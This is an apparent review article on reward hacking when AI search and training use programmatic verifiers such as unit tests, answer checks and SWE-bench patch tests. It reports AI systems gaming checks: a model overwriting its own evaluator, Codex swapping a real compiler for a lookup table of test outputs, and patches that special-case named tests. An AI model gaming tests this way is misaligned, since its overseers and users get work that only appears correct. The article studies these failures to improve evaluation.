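# Whether searching against programmatic verifiers escapes evaluator exploitation

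## The claim that programs cannot be gamed, and what would make it true

Many AI systems solve problems by search, generating a large number of candidate answers and keeping the ones that an evaluator accepts or scores highly. The candidates may come from sampling a language model repeatedly, from mutating and recombining earlier attempts, or from an agent that works and retries for hours. With any of these methods, if the evaluator makes mistakes, a wide enough search tends to find them. The system then returns a bad answer that scores well, which researchers call reward hacking.

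Choosing a hotel by its guest rating works in much the same way. A traveller who compares three hotels will probably end up with the best of them, but one who sorts ten thousand will find many near the top that have only a few reviews, all written by the owner's relatives. The ratings in the longer list are no less accurate on average. But sorting selects for anything that raises a rating, and some of the ten thousand hotels have raised theirs without being good.

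In much of language-model training, the evaluator is a reward model, which learns to predict which answers people prefer. Annotators see a prompt with two responses, *a* and *b*, and pick one. Training then adjusts the model's scores *r* so that σ(r(a) − r(b)) matches the probability that people prefer *a*, where σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, define the error of such an evaluator as its score minus the score that a perfect judge would give. The highest-scoring candidate is therefore the one with the highest sum of quality and error. Among a few candidates, the one that wins usually does so on quality, but the more candidates there are, the more likely it is that one wins because its error is unusually large. Srivastava and Aggarwal also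 cite an experiment by Gao and colleagues, which found that as optimization against a reward model gets stronger, the model's score can keep rising after the true quality has levelled off or begun to fall. This happens both in training and when a system samples N answers and keeps the highest-scoring one.

A programmatic verifier is a fixed program that accepts, rejects or scores a candidate by running it or comparing it with a standard, without learned judgment. Unit-test suites, exact-answer checks and proof checkers are the usual examples. Confident prose doesn't affect their results, and several researchers have concluded that they leave a search nothing to exploit.

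### Who makes the claim

Most of the argument has been about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a model by running a programmatic verifier on its answers and making the accepted ones more likely. RLVR amounts to a search with memory, since each round samples from a model changed by the verifier's earlier results.

The Chinese company DeepSeek popularized the method with its reasoning model R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the rules. In mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a set place, such as a box, so a program could compare it with the known answer. In competition programming, a compiler and predefined test cases checked the code. DeepSeek used no neural reward model on these tasks because it had seen reward hacking of such models in large-scale training, and because retraining them takes compute and complicates the pipeline. It used learned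 reward models for general requests, which rules could not check, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final training stage, because it had found that longer exposure may lead to hacking.

This is a comparative claim that learned evaluators are easier to exploit than rules. Results in *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) support it. A fine-tuned judge's scores diverged from an independent grader's after about 450 training iterations, while a rule-based checker's did not. DeepSeek calls its rules "reliable" and adds that reliable rewards are hard to build for tasks such as writing.

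In *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (PRIME), Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) adopt exact match with the known answer as "unhackable rewards", an idea they credit to DeepSeek and two other groups. In the same passage, however, they define the reward for code as the fraction of test cases passed, not an exact match, so a wrong program can earn most of the reward. Earlier in the paper, they also concede that rewarding only the outcome may encourage correct answers that rest on incorrect reasoning. These weaknesses matter more to PRIME than to most methods because it continually retrains a learned reward model on the rule's outputs, so any mistake in the rule also passes into that model.

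Srivastava and Aggarwal state the claim most boldly, writing that RLVR effectively eliminates reward hacking: "The model cannot trick a compiler or a formal proof checker." They withdraw much of this claim in their criticism of the same method, where they say that if a unit-test suite is not exhaustive, the model will exploit the gaps and produce solutions that pass the tests but fail to generalize. The two statements are compatible only because a compiler and a test suite check different things. A compiler establishes that a program is well-formed, which is rarely the goal in itself.

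*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, names these three works as sources of the assumption that verifiable rewards are hard to game. The assumption still appears in recent papers. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), whose experiments use deliberately degraded verifiers, opens by saying that the verifier is exact in mathematics and code. *VeriGate* (2026) claims more carefully that rewards for correct outcomes are difficult to hack "when the verifier is trustworthy". That condition needs spelling out, because the claim depends almost entirely on it.

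### What a trustworthy verifier would have to be

Let x stand for a candidate. Write V(x) if the verifier accepts x. Write S(x) if x meets the specification, meaning the exact condition that the verifier exists to test. Write G(x) if x achieves the goal, meaning what the designer actually wants. The basic terms are then:

- V is sound if V(x) implies S(x) for every x: it accepts only candidates that meet the specification.
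- V is complete if S(x) implies V(x) for every x: it accepts every candidate that meets the specification.
- The specification gap is the set of candidates for which S(x) holds and G(x) does not.
- A false positive is a candidate for which V(x) holds and G(x) does not. A false negative is the reverse, a good candidate that V rejects.
- An exploit is a false positive that a search reaches because V accepts it, whether or not any intent lies behind it.

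Suppose someone wants a program that sorts any list of numbers, and checks candidates by running them on five particular lists. G(x) is "x sorts every list" and S(x) is "x returns the right output on these five". A verifier that runs the five tests correctly is both sound and complete for S, but it still passes a program that stores the five answers and returns garbage for everything else. Writing an answer that works only for the inputs the verifier is known to check is called special-casing. Here it falls in the specification gap, because the program satisfies S but not G. One could instead take "sorts every list" as the specification and call the verifier unsound. The choice is partly a matter of convention, but keeping S close to what the verifier tests separates bugs in the verifier from bad choices about what to check.

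Now suppose that three things hold:

- V is sound for S.
- S(x) implies G(x), so the specification gap is empty.
- The search can neither alter V nor read its secrets, such as hidden test inputs.

V has accepted any x that the search returns. Since V is sound, S(x) holds, and since the gap is empty, G(x) holds too, so x is not a false positive. This argument doesn't depend on how many candidates there were or how they were produced. It applies to ten samples from a weak model and to ten billion from a model that has trained against V for a year. No comparable argument is available for a learned reward model, because nobody can show that it makes no errors on any possible answer.

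The search must not alter V because the argument is about one particular program, and a search that rewrites V gets its verdicts from a different one. It must not read secrets because designers often rely on secrecy to keep the gap nearly empty. For example, suppose a verifier runs a sorting program on a thousand hidden random lists. Almost any wrong program whose author has not seen the lists will fail on at least one of them, so for such programs passing is nearly equivalent to being correct. But an author who has the lists can store the thousand answers in a program that passes without being able to sort. Secrecy is logically unnecessary if V is sound and the gap is empty, since an accepted answer is then good no matter what the search has read.

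### How each condition fails

Soundness fails when a bug in the checker makes V accept something that does not meet V's own specification. Gupta and Joshi report such a bug from an audit of software for checking mathematical answers. A chain of comparison rules accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more, which is what a relative tolerance of one part in ten thousand would produce. Even the kernel of a proof assistant, the small part that decides whether a formal proof is valid, can contain a bug.

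A specification gap can exist even when the verifier has no bugs. *TritonRL* (2025) concerns models that are meant to write new, custom low-level routines for graphics processors. Models passed the unit tests by calling ready-made modules from PyTorch, a standard software library. The outputs were right and the tests ran correctly, but the designers did not get the custom routines they had asked for.

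A comparison of common verifiers with typical goals shows that the size of the gap depends on the goal as much as on the verifier.

| Verifier | What acceptance establishes, if the verifier is sound | A typical goal | What falls in the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compiler | The program is well-formed | A program that does its job | Nearly every wrong program |
| Unit-test suite | The outputs are right on the tested inputs | Right outputs on all inputs | Programs that fail only on untested inputs |
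| Exact-answer check | The final answer equals the answer key | A right answer by valid reasoning | Lucky guesses, flawed reasoning, copies of a wrong key |
| Proof checker | The proof establishes the formal statement | A proof of the intended theorem | Proofs of a statement that says something else |

Whether "unhackable" fits the row for exact-answer checks depends on the user's goal. If the user wants only the right final answer and the key is correct, there is no gap to exploit and the word is close to fair. If the user also wants valid reasoning, a correct answer reached through flawed steps is already a false positive, as Gupta and Joshi point out.

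Tampering happens when the search can reach the verifier or its secrets. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) describes test environments in which designers plant loopholes so that a program can flag every use of them. One loophole, from earlier work by Roth and colleagues, is a hidden solution file, and opening it counts as a hack. A more drastic form of tampering is rewriting the verifier. Gupta and Joshi summarize an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which models trained on coding problems could overwrite their own evaluator. Early attempts failed, and the models went back to ordinary solutions. Later attempts succeeded, most readily where honest solutions rarely earned reward. One small model, Phi-4-mini, reached a hack rate of 99.9% and solved 1.2% of its problems on a single try.

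Gupta and Joshi list four sources of error in RLVR, which fit the same scheme. Wrong answer keys create a specification gap. Faults in extracting the answer from a response, or in the checker's rules, can make the checker unsound or incomplete. Access to the verifier or its surroundings permits tampering.

### Why the two kinds of error cost so differently

The three conditions deliberately omit completeness. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) explain why a search can tolerate false negatives. If one sample in ten is correct, and the checker rejects half of the correct samples but accepts no wrong ones, the search needs twenty samples on average instead of ten, and the answer it returns is still correct. A checker could in principle reject every correct answer, in which case the search would never finish, but Stroebl et al. consider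 it unclear whether this happens in practice.

When a verifier gives pass/fail verdicts, a false positive ends the search, because the system has an accepted answer and no sign that it is wrong. Further sampling would not help. The verifier would accept the next false positive too, so resampling can raise accuracy only up to a limit, however much computing power is used. When the verifier gives scores instead, the search may continue, but the false positive can outrank and displace legitimate candidates.

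A designer who has to choose should usually prefer a strict checker that rejects good answers over a lenient one that accepts bad ones. This advice is somewhat weaker for training, because rejecting a correct answer teaches the model nothing or teaches it to avoid something right. Gupta and Joshi report that false negatives from ordinary answer-checking rules slow early learning and lower final accuracy.

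False positives can also multiply during training. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses a fixed verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Let p be the probability that it accepts an answer, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The training reward is p, while the rate of correct answers is p(1 − q). If p starts at 50% and q at 10%, 45% of answers are correct. If training then raises p to 80% and q to 50%, the reward rises by 30 points while the rate of correct answers falls to 40%. The paper also finds a feedback loop in which false positives influence each training update in proportion to their share of accepted answers, although other effects in the update can offset this.

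Moya and colleagues prove that monitoring a training run cannot reveal whether the verifier accepts wrong answers without further knowledge of which answers are correct. Suppose the same verifier is used in two cases, one where every answer it accepts is correct and one where some are wrong. Training uses only the verdicts, which are the same in both cases, so the complete record of the run, including every answer, parameter and gradient, has the same probability distribution in both. A monitor that relies on that record must therefore raise the alarm equally often whether or not there are false positives.

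One proposed remedy is to audit some accepted answers against independent knowledge of what is correct. In one experiment with a language model, the verifier's reward rose while correctness fell, and a correction based on such audits reversed the trend. Evidence of false positives therefore has to come from outside the verifier, such as from a longer test suite or a person who knows the subject and reads the accepted answers.

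## Resampling code until short unit tests pass

The simplest search against a programmatic verifier asks a model for programs until one passes every test in a small set, then returns that program. Measuring how often the returned program is wrong requires a better check than the one the search used. Such a check exists for two standard sets of Python exercises. HumanEval has 164 short functions to write, and MBPP has several hundred simple programming tasks. Each exercise has only a few tests. Liu and colleagues later generated many more tests for the same exercises and published the enlarged sets as HumanEval+ and MBPP+.

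Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests as the verifier and the larger suites to judge whether programs were actually correct. One HumanEval exercise asks for the positive numbers in a list. CodeGen-6B, an early code-writing model, produced a program that picks out the positive numbers but also truncates each one to an integer. The program passes the original tests, which use only integers, but fails the larger suite, which includes decimals. Another exercise asks for number words such as "three" and "one" in sorted order, and Code Llama 7B wrote a program that drops repeated words. Both programs look like real attempts at the exercise that contain a bug.

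### The ceiling across models

Stroebl and colleagues used at least 200 programs per exercise from each model on HumanEval and at least 50 on MBPP. They raised the number to 1,000 for Command Light, a weak model that still passed nothing on a substantial fraction of the HumanEval exercises. For each model, they compared single-sample accuracy, the chance that a single program is correct according to the larger suite, with the share of correct programs among those that pass the original tests. That share is the accuracy a search would reach with an unlimited budget, because it would keep going until a program passes.

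The two numbers rise together, in a nearly straight line across several model families. Weak models therefore pass the short tests less often, and the solutions that pass are more likely to be wrong. Even with unlimited resampling, many of the weaker models would be less accurate than GPT-4o with one sample, although on the short tests alone they would eventually appear to catch up.

Poor tests on a subset of the exercises cause most of this effect. Stroebl and colleagues dropped exercises whose tests appeared faulty, which left 150 from HumanEval and 321 from MBPP. On 70 of the HumanEval exercises and 128 of the MBPP exercises, less than 90% of accepted programs were correct. The accepted but wrong programs were also worse written, breaking instructions about naming, comments and line length more often than the correct ones.

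### Why more tries do not help

Consider one exercise and a model that draws each program independently. Let p be the chance that a program is correct, and f the chance that it is wrong but passes the tests. Assume that every correct program passes. Each try then has three possible outcomes:

- With probability p, the search accepts a correct program and stops.
- With probability f, it accepts a wrong program and stops.
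- With probability 1 − p − f, it rejects the program and tries again.

The search returns a correct program on try k if it rejected the first k − 1 programs and the next one is correct, which has probability (1 − p − f)^(k−1) × p. For a wrong program the probability is the same with f in place of p. At every k, then, correct and wrong answers occur in the ratio p to f. Adding up any number of tries leaves that ratio unchanged, so given that the search has returned something, the answer is correct with probability

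p / (p + f).

This expression does not include the number of tries allowed. More tries make the search more likely to return an answer, but they don't make that answer more trustworthy.

When exercises differ in difficulty, extra tries make the average accepted answer worse. Suppose there is an easy exercise with p = 0.60 and f = 0.01, so an accepted program is correct 98% of the time. A second, harder exercise has the same f but p = 0.001, so an accepted program is correct only 9% of the time. The table shows the effect of raising the limit on tries per exercise.

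| Tries allowed per exercise | Expected correct answers | Expected wrong answers accepted | Exercises with no answer | Share of accepted answers that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.601 | 0.020 | 1.379 | 97% |
| 10 | 0.993 | 0.112 | 0.895 | 90% |
| 100 | 1.044 | 0.625 | 0.331 | 63% |
| No limit | 1.075 | 0.925 | 0 | 54% |

The expected number of correct answers keeps rising down the table, but nearly all the gain after the tenth try comes from the hard exercise, where ten wrong programs pass the tests for every correct one that does. A user who sees only the verifier's results would believe that the search had solved both exercises.

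Stroebl and colleagues also found that the share of false positives rose with the number of tries. They call this surprising at first, since each try is independent of the earlier ones. The share rose because difficulty was strongly bimodal, with the models solving many exercises almost every time and others almost never. To model this, they divided the HumanEval exercises into easy and hard ones for Llama 3.1 8B. The model wrote a correct program 87% of the time on the easy exercises and 13% on the hard ones, and the tests rejected three in four wrong programs. Putting those values into p / (p + f) gives a ceiling of about 96% for the easy exercises and 37% for the hard ones.

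The number of failures before a pass is therefore evidence about whether the passing program is correct. In the two-exercise example, a program that passes on the first try is correct 97% of the time. If the first pass comes on the eleventh try, the exercise is almost certainly the hard one, and the program has less than a 10% chance of being correct. A system that reports only "all tests passed" omits this evidence.

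### When a wrong pass has a cost

Counting correct answers makes sense only if wrong ones do no harm. A program that passes its tests but has a subtle bug may end up in use, and finding the bug later can take more work than the program saved. If a wrong accepted answer in the two-exercise example does as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit is five tries per exercise. If it does four times as much harm, the best limit is three. Further tries mostly add answers to the hard exercise, which on average do more harm than good.

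Stroebl and colleagues ran this calculation on real samples from HumanEval. They took 200 programs per exercise, shuffled their order 1,000 times, and scored each possible limit on the number of tries. A correct answer earned 1 point and a search that found nothing earned 0. They tested penalties of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 points for accepting a wrong answer, and did not penalize computing. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four models they plotted from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero, meaning that the model was not worth using.

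These numbers depend on the model. False positives rose steeply with the number of tries for Llama 3.1 70B, but much more gradually for the Code Llama and Command families, so the best limit on tries for those families was much higher at low costs. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference. They also applied one limit to every exercise. A user who could tell in advance which exercises were hard could do better by searching longer on the easy ones and declining the hard ones.

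### Newer tests of the ceiling

Stroebl and colleagues posted their paper in 2024 and published it at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2026. The models they tested are now old. The strongest was GPT-4o, and others, such as CodeGen and Vicuna 7B, were already dated in 2024. The ceiling applies to any model, but it matters less when the model is usually right. If a model solves an exercise 99% of the time, p / (p + f) is at least 99% even if the tests catch no errors. For stronger models, the ceiling matters on harder problems.

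Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, derived a more general version, which also covers verifiers that reject some correct answers. Let T be the chance that the verifier accepts a correct answer and F the chance that it accepts a wrong one. An accepted answer is then correct with probability

Tp / (Tp + F(1 − p)).

When T = 1 this is the earlier formula, since f = F(1 − p). False negatives lower the search's accuracy unless F is zero, meaning that no wrong answers get through. With p = 0.1 and f = 0.01, an accepted answer is correct 91% of the time when T = 1 and 83% when T = 0.5.

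Many verifiers give a score, and the user sets the threshold for accepting an answer. A stricter threshold lowers both T and F, and the ROC curve plots one against the other. Dorner and colleagues proved that with a very large budget, accuracy depends only on the curve's shape at the strictest thresholds. With a small budget, it depends on the shape at the lenient end. The two ends can differ in almost any way, so early gains from extra samples don't show where the gains will stop. The same limit applies to a search that draws a fixed number of answers and keeps the highest-scoring one.

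Their experiments used Qwen3 and Llama models as learned judges of answers to mathematics problems, and the formulas closely predicted the measured accuracies. On one problem, several judges gave almost the same accuracy when the search chose among up to three answers, but their accuracies diverged when it chose among more. These experiments confirm the mathematics but don't show how often real unit tests misjudge programs. A pass/fail test suite is also a simpler case, because once a program has to pass every test, the threshold can't be raised and the check can be tightened only by adding or improving tests. In experiments with Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) also found a regime in which performance stops improving (*Test-Time Verification via Optimal Transport*).

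Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly for code in *Test-Time Self-Play*. They used Qwen3-8B on competitive-programming problems released between February and May 2025, after the model's training data ended. They kept the problems the model solved at least once in 512 tries but less than 70% of the time, and varied the strength of the verifier. Some verifiers were artificial and rejected 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of wrong programs. Others ran the benchmark's public tests, its private tests, or both. More samples helped mainly when the verifier was strong enough to reject wrong programs.

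If a model solves a problem one time in ten and the tests reject 75% of its wrong programs, then by the formula an accepted program is correct only 31% of the time. Raising that to 90% would require tests that reject almost 99% of wrong programs. A suite that rejects most wrong programs can therefore be far too weak for problems the model rarely solves, which are the ones where people most want to resample.

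The other way to raise the ceiling is to increase p. Yoshiyama and colleagues did this by having one copy of the model invent practice problems related to the target while another copy trained on them, without using the target's own tests. With no verifier for the target, the share of correct submissions rose by 35 percentage points, and it stayed roughly constant across verifier strengths. But on problems the model solved at most 10% of the time, the method gained almost nothing, and ordinary resampling with a strong verifier was slightly better.

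### When the search learns from the tests

So far f has been fixed for a given model and exercise, which is reasonable when samples are independent. But many coding systems show the model which tests failed and ask it to revise its program, so both p and f can change from one try to the next. If they are p_k and f_k on try k, a program accepted on that try is correct with probability p_k / (p_k + f_k). Overall accuracy is the average of these probabilities, weighted by how often the search stops at each try, and it can end up above or below the original ceiling.

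In the hard exercise above, an accepted program is correct 9% of the time. Feedback can raise or lower that figure even if the tests stay the same. If the feedback leads the model to the real bug and raises p to 0.1 while f stays at 0.01, the figure rises to 91%. But the feedback might also reveal the expected outputs, which the model can then store in the program. If that raises f to 0.5 and leaves p at 0.001, the figure falls to 0.2%.

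*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of search with coding agents on 30 larger tasks, from a parser for a simple data format to an operating-system kernel. The agents included Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6. They saw a written specification and a set of tests, each covering one feature, and could run the tests and revise their code repeatedly. Hidden tests then checked whether the features worked together, as the specification required. Most combinations of agent and search method scored close to perfect on the visible tests, but their hidden scores varied widely. Claude Code's hidden score was 43 to 48 percentage points below its visible score, depending on the search method.

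More search did not reliably close the gap, which stayed above zero throughout the runs and often widened in the worst cases. In one run, Codex had to write a C compiler. An early version was a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later, the agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line lookup table. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search method kept whichever version had the higher visible score, so it replaced the real compiler with the table.

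Special-casing this blatant was rare. More often, an agent had written separate code for each feature, and the parts failed when a hidden test combined them. One database program, for example, passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its code for grouping results could not handle columns that came from joining two tables. Some of the gap therefore comes from the difficulty of building a large program, and would exist even if the agents had never seen the tests. The compiler run is clearer evidence about search, because a better program was available and the selection rule rejected it.

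Adding visible tests that combine features had mixed effects. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, but on the C compiler it grew by 25. Zhao and colleagues suggest that better tests help an agent that can do the task but lacks the signal, and can backfire when the task is too hard for it. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) concludes more broadly from its work on training coding agents that no fixed reward remains effective as the model becomes more capable.

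### Training against leaky tests

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) directly tested the effect of training a model on the results of short tests. The training did much less damage than one might expect, given the particular risk that every false positive makes a wrong program more likely next time. Zhang preregistered the main questions and criteria before collecting the data, and labelled later analyses as exploratory.

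The experiment trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a small code-writing model, on 250 MBPP exercises. Five runs used the original tests as the reward, about 3 per exercise, and five used the extra MBPP+ tests, about 105 per exercise. The runs were otherwise the same, and each lasted 400 training steps. In each step the model wrote eight programs per exercise, and training made a program more likely if its reward was above the average of the eight and less likely if it was below. Zhang then scored all the trained models with the extra tests on 292 exercises not used in training, 128 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval+.

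The models trained on the original tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward during training than the others. On the new exercises they scored 0.20 points lower, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.42 points higher to 0.74 lower. Zhang had decided in advance to treat a deficit of less than 1.5 points as acceptably small, and the whole interval is well within that margin. The weak tests inflated the training scores without measurably harming performance on the new exercises.

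The difference is small partly because the models learned little. Training raised scores on new exercises by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on MBPP and 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval+, so a loss of 0.75 points would be roughly a third of the benefit. The experiment rules out a large absolute loss, but weak tests might do more harm in a training run where the model learned much more.

#### How many of the false positives were wrong

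Zhang counted a rewarded program as a false positive if it passed the original tests and failed the extra ones. Zhang classified all 2,821 false positives in the main experiment under written rules approved by a human adjudicator. Of these, 1,342 (47.57%, with a 95% interval from 36.4% to 60.5%) were definitely wrong. Most of the others had failed for reasons unrelated to the quality of the program. Some of the extra tests rejected correct code or used inputs that the exercise did not allow. Others depended on an unstated convention or a time limit. The share of definitely wrong programs was 68.84% under the first version of the rules, and it fell as Zhang identified more faults in the tests.

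Some of the 8.37-point difference in reward therefore probably comes from extra tests that are too strict, rather than original tests that are too lenient. The audit also suggests that the ceiling Stroebl and colleagues measured may be too low, because they too treated the larger suites' verdicts as correct. If those suites mark 90% of a model's accepted programs as correct, and half of the remaining 10% are actually fine, the real ceiling would be 95%. The correction may be smaller because Stroebl and colleagues removed the exercises with the most obvious faults, and any bugs that the larger suites miss would lower the ceiling again. Although the exact percentages are uncertain, Zhang's audit still leaves many programs that passed the original tests and were definitely wrong.

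#### Selection of errors the model already made

Several exploratory findings suggest that training did not teach the model to exploit the tests:

- False positives made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a change too small to distinguish from zero.
- Zhang looked closely at 11 persistent sources of false positives and sampled new programs from the untrained models. On 9 of the 11, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among the untrained models' false positives as among the trained models'.
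- On the exercise that was the largest persistent source, all 55 definitely wrong programs were different. A model that had discovered a profitable trick would be expected to repeat it.
- A scan for signs of deliberate test-gaming found none.

The errors were also predictable. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per exercise from the model and measured how often those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. Exercises with higher failure rates also tended to have more false positives during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80 (1 would mean the same order). On exercises that the check had flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on those it had found clean. That result was preregistered, and it gives developers a way to find weak tests with little computation before they train on them.

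A theorem by Dorner and colleagues helps to explain the pattern. They considered training with a pass/fail reward and a penalty for moving away from the original model. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the best possible trained model behaves exactly like the original model resampled until it passes. Such training makes passing programs more common but keeps the ratio of correct to wrong ones at p to f. But Zhang's runs had no such penalty. Without it, a model that always returned the same wrong but passing program would earn full reward on that exercise, so the objective didn't rule out drifting towards false positives. The models didn't measurably drift that way in 400 steps.

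In other experiments, small models have learned to exploit a verifier, as Phi-4-mini did when it could overwrite its own evaluator. A likely reason for the difference is that one way of overwriting an evaluator works on every problem, so each success reinforces the same behaviour. The bugs in Zhang's experiment are specific to an exercise, so truncating decimals to integers may pass the tests for one function but earns no reward on the next. The errors are also persistent, unlike the random mistakes that many studies of noisy rewards add to a verifier, so they don't average out over training.

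#### How far the result extends

Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models, deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The shares of definitely wrong programs were 45.37% and 62.78%, and the check before training again predicted where false positives would appear. Results were less consistent on new exercises with weak original tests, where the model from the first experiment did 1.60 points worse after training on the original tests and the DeepSeek model did 1.39 points better. Neither result is strong enough to establish an effect.

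A preregistered follow-up doubled training to 800 steps for these two models and found no growth in exploitation. The experiment was sensitive enough to make this a meaningful negative result for the DeepSeek model, but it would probably have missed a rise of about four points over the run for the Llama model. Both models trained on the same 250 exercises as before, so the follow-up did not test new kinds of task.

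All three models have between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, and all the exercises are short. Zhao and colleagues found that the worst gaps between visible and hidden tests grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size. Zhang cites that result as a reason not to extend the findings to longer tasks, and leaves open whether larger models would learn to exploit the same weak tests.

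## Wrong patches that pass a repository's tests

In a real software project, a fix is usually a patch, a small set of changes to a large existing program. The project's tests cover only part of what that program does, so a search can find a patch that passes every test but breaks something they don't check. This risk hardly arises when a model writes one short function from scratch.

### Early program repair

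Researchers encountered this problem years before language models could write useful code. GenProg, a repair system whose best-known results date from 2012, started from a program that failed at least one test. It mutated and recombined versions of the program, favouring those that passed more tests, until one passed them all. Its developers reported fixes for 55 of 105 defects in open-source C programs.

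In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the 414 patches behind that result. Only 110 gave the right output on every test. GenProg had accepted the other 304 because the scripts that ran the tests were faulty. Many of these scripts checked only that a program had exited without reporting an error. Of the 110, 5 were correct, and those 5 fixed 2 of the 105 defects. Most of the false positives came from an unsound verifier, and nearly all the rest came from the specification gap.

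Of the 110 patches that passed, 104 amounted to deleting a single piece of functionality. The wrong patches typically removed code for a feature that only the failing test exercised. In the image library libtiff, patches removed a faulty check for integer overflow, which restored a known security hole. A patched version of the compression tool gzip could no longer decompress ordinary files. To show how little the rest of GenProg's machinery contributed, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that could only remove functionality. Kali found passing patches for 27 defects and correct patches for 3, compared with 18 and 2 for GenProg.

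They also reran GenProg with repaired scripts and added tests that exposed each wrong patch. This produced 13 new patches for two defects, all of them wrong. After they added two more tests, GenProg found no patches. One likely reason is that GenProg couldn't generate most of the correct patches. A later system could express correct patches for 20 of the defects, but only 3 of those patches were among the changes GenProg could make. When a search almost never generates a correct patch, better tests will usually leave it with no patch.

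### Checking patches against the reference fix

Language models write correct patches far more often than GenProg did, so the main concern is now how many wrong patches still pass the tests. Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes each task as an issue that developers had already resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the issue text and the code from before the fix. Hidden tests then check that the patch resolves the issue and that existing features still work. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

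*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measures how many of these tasks accept a wrong patch. It covers 49 tasks from the astronomy library Astropy and the web framework Django. The attacker is a language model that receives the issue, the tests that a fix must make pass, and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, which it must not copy. It then writes up to three patches meant to pass the tests without solving the issue. Rajan uses the benchmark's own grader to test the patches in which the attacker reports fairly high confidence.

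A patch that passes may still be correct, since a model told to write a bad fix can write a good one. Rajan therefore compares every passing patch with the reference fix:

1. A program compares the changed lines, ignoring spacing and comments. If they match, the patch is a copy of the reference fix.
2. Otherwise, another model writes a short script that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and labels the inputs that the issue describes.
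3. The script runs twice on the reference fix, to discard any input whose result varies, and once on the patch.

Rajan calls a task hackable if at least one passing patch gives a different result from the reference fix on some input. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 25 patches passed the tests, across 14 tasks. On three of those tasks, every passing patch was the reference fix. Without comparing patches to the reference fix, Rajan would have counted those three as hackable too, and the rate would have been 28.6% of tasks instead of 22.4%.

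The comparison matters even more when the attacker has not seen the reference fix. Claude Sonnet 5.5 still reproduced that fix in 28 of 91 passing patches, and described one of them as the "minimal true fix". When a fix is small, solving the problem may be the shortest way to pass the tests. The model may also have memorized some of the fixes in training.

| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Tasks where a patch differs on an input the issue describes |
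| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4, shown part of the reference fix | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the reference fix | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown it | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The tests are the same in every row, so the hackability rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests, and a suite that looks fairly safe against one model can be weak against its successor. The jump from 22.4% to 57.8% is unlikely to be due to chance, because the Sonnet 5.5 figures are averages over three runs that gave similar results.

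A patch can also differ from the reference fix and still be acceptable, for instance if it differs only on inputs the issue never mentions, so the last column is stricter. Rajan also had the 18 differing patches from Sonnet 4 read individually. Eleven were clearly hacks and seven were borderline. Counting only the clear hacks leaves 8 hackable tasks out of 49.

Many of the clear hacks special-cased the tests. One patch applied the fix only while either of two particular tests was running. Another was supposed to convert any block of binary data to bytes, but always returned "memoryview", the content of the test's example. A third repaired missing documentation only for a property called "bar", the name used in the test. These patches are much more blatant than CodeGen's truncated decimals on HumanEval, as one would expect from a model told to cheat.

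### Wrong fixes in training data

An attack shows what the tests permit, but an agent trying to solve the issue might never write such a patch. To see what ordinary agents produce, Rajan used a training set published by SWE-smith, a project that creates tasks by inserting bugs into working code. The set contains 5,016 agent runs, each kept because its patch passed the tests. The project's researchers had used these runs to fine-tune a coding model, SWE-agent-LM-32B.

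Rajan compared 873 of these patches with the reference fixes, one per task, after setting aside patches identical to the reference. Of the 873, 60.7% behaved differently from the reference on some input, and 19.4% (169 patches) did so on a case that the issue describes. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed those 169 and judged 60 to be wrong fixes, or 6.9% of the 873. It judged 91 to have harmless differences, such as in ordering or format, and found 18 unclear. A second model agreed on 56 of the 60 and marked 32 more as wrong, so the rate of wrong fixes is 6.4% if both models must agree and 10.5% if either is enough. The 19.4% comes from running the code, but the wrong-fix rates depend on the models' judgment, and no person labelled any of the patches.

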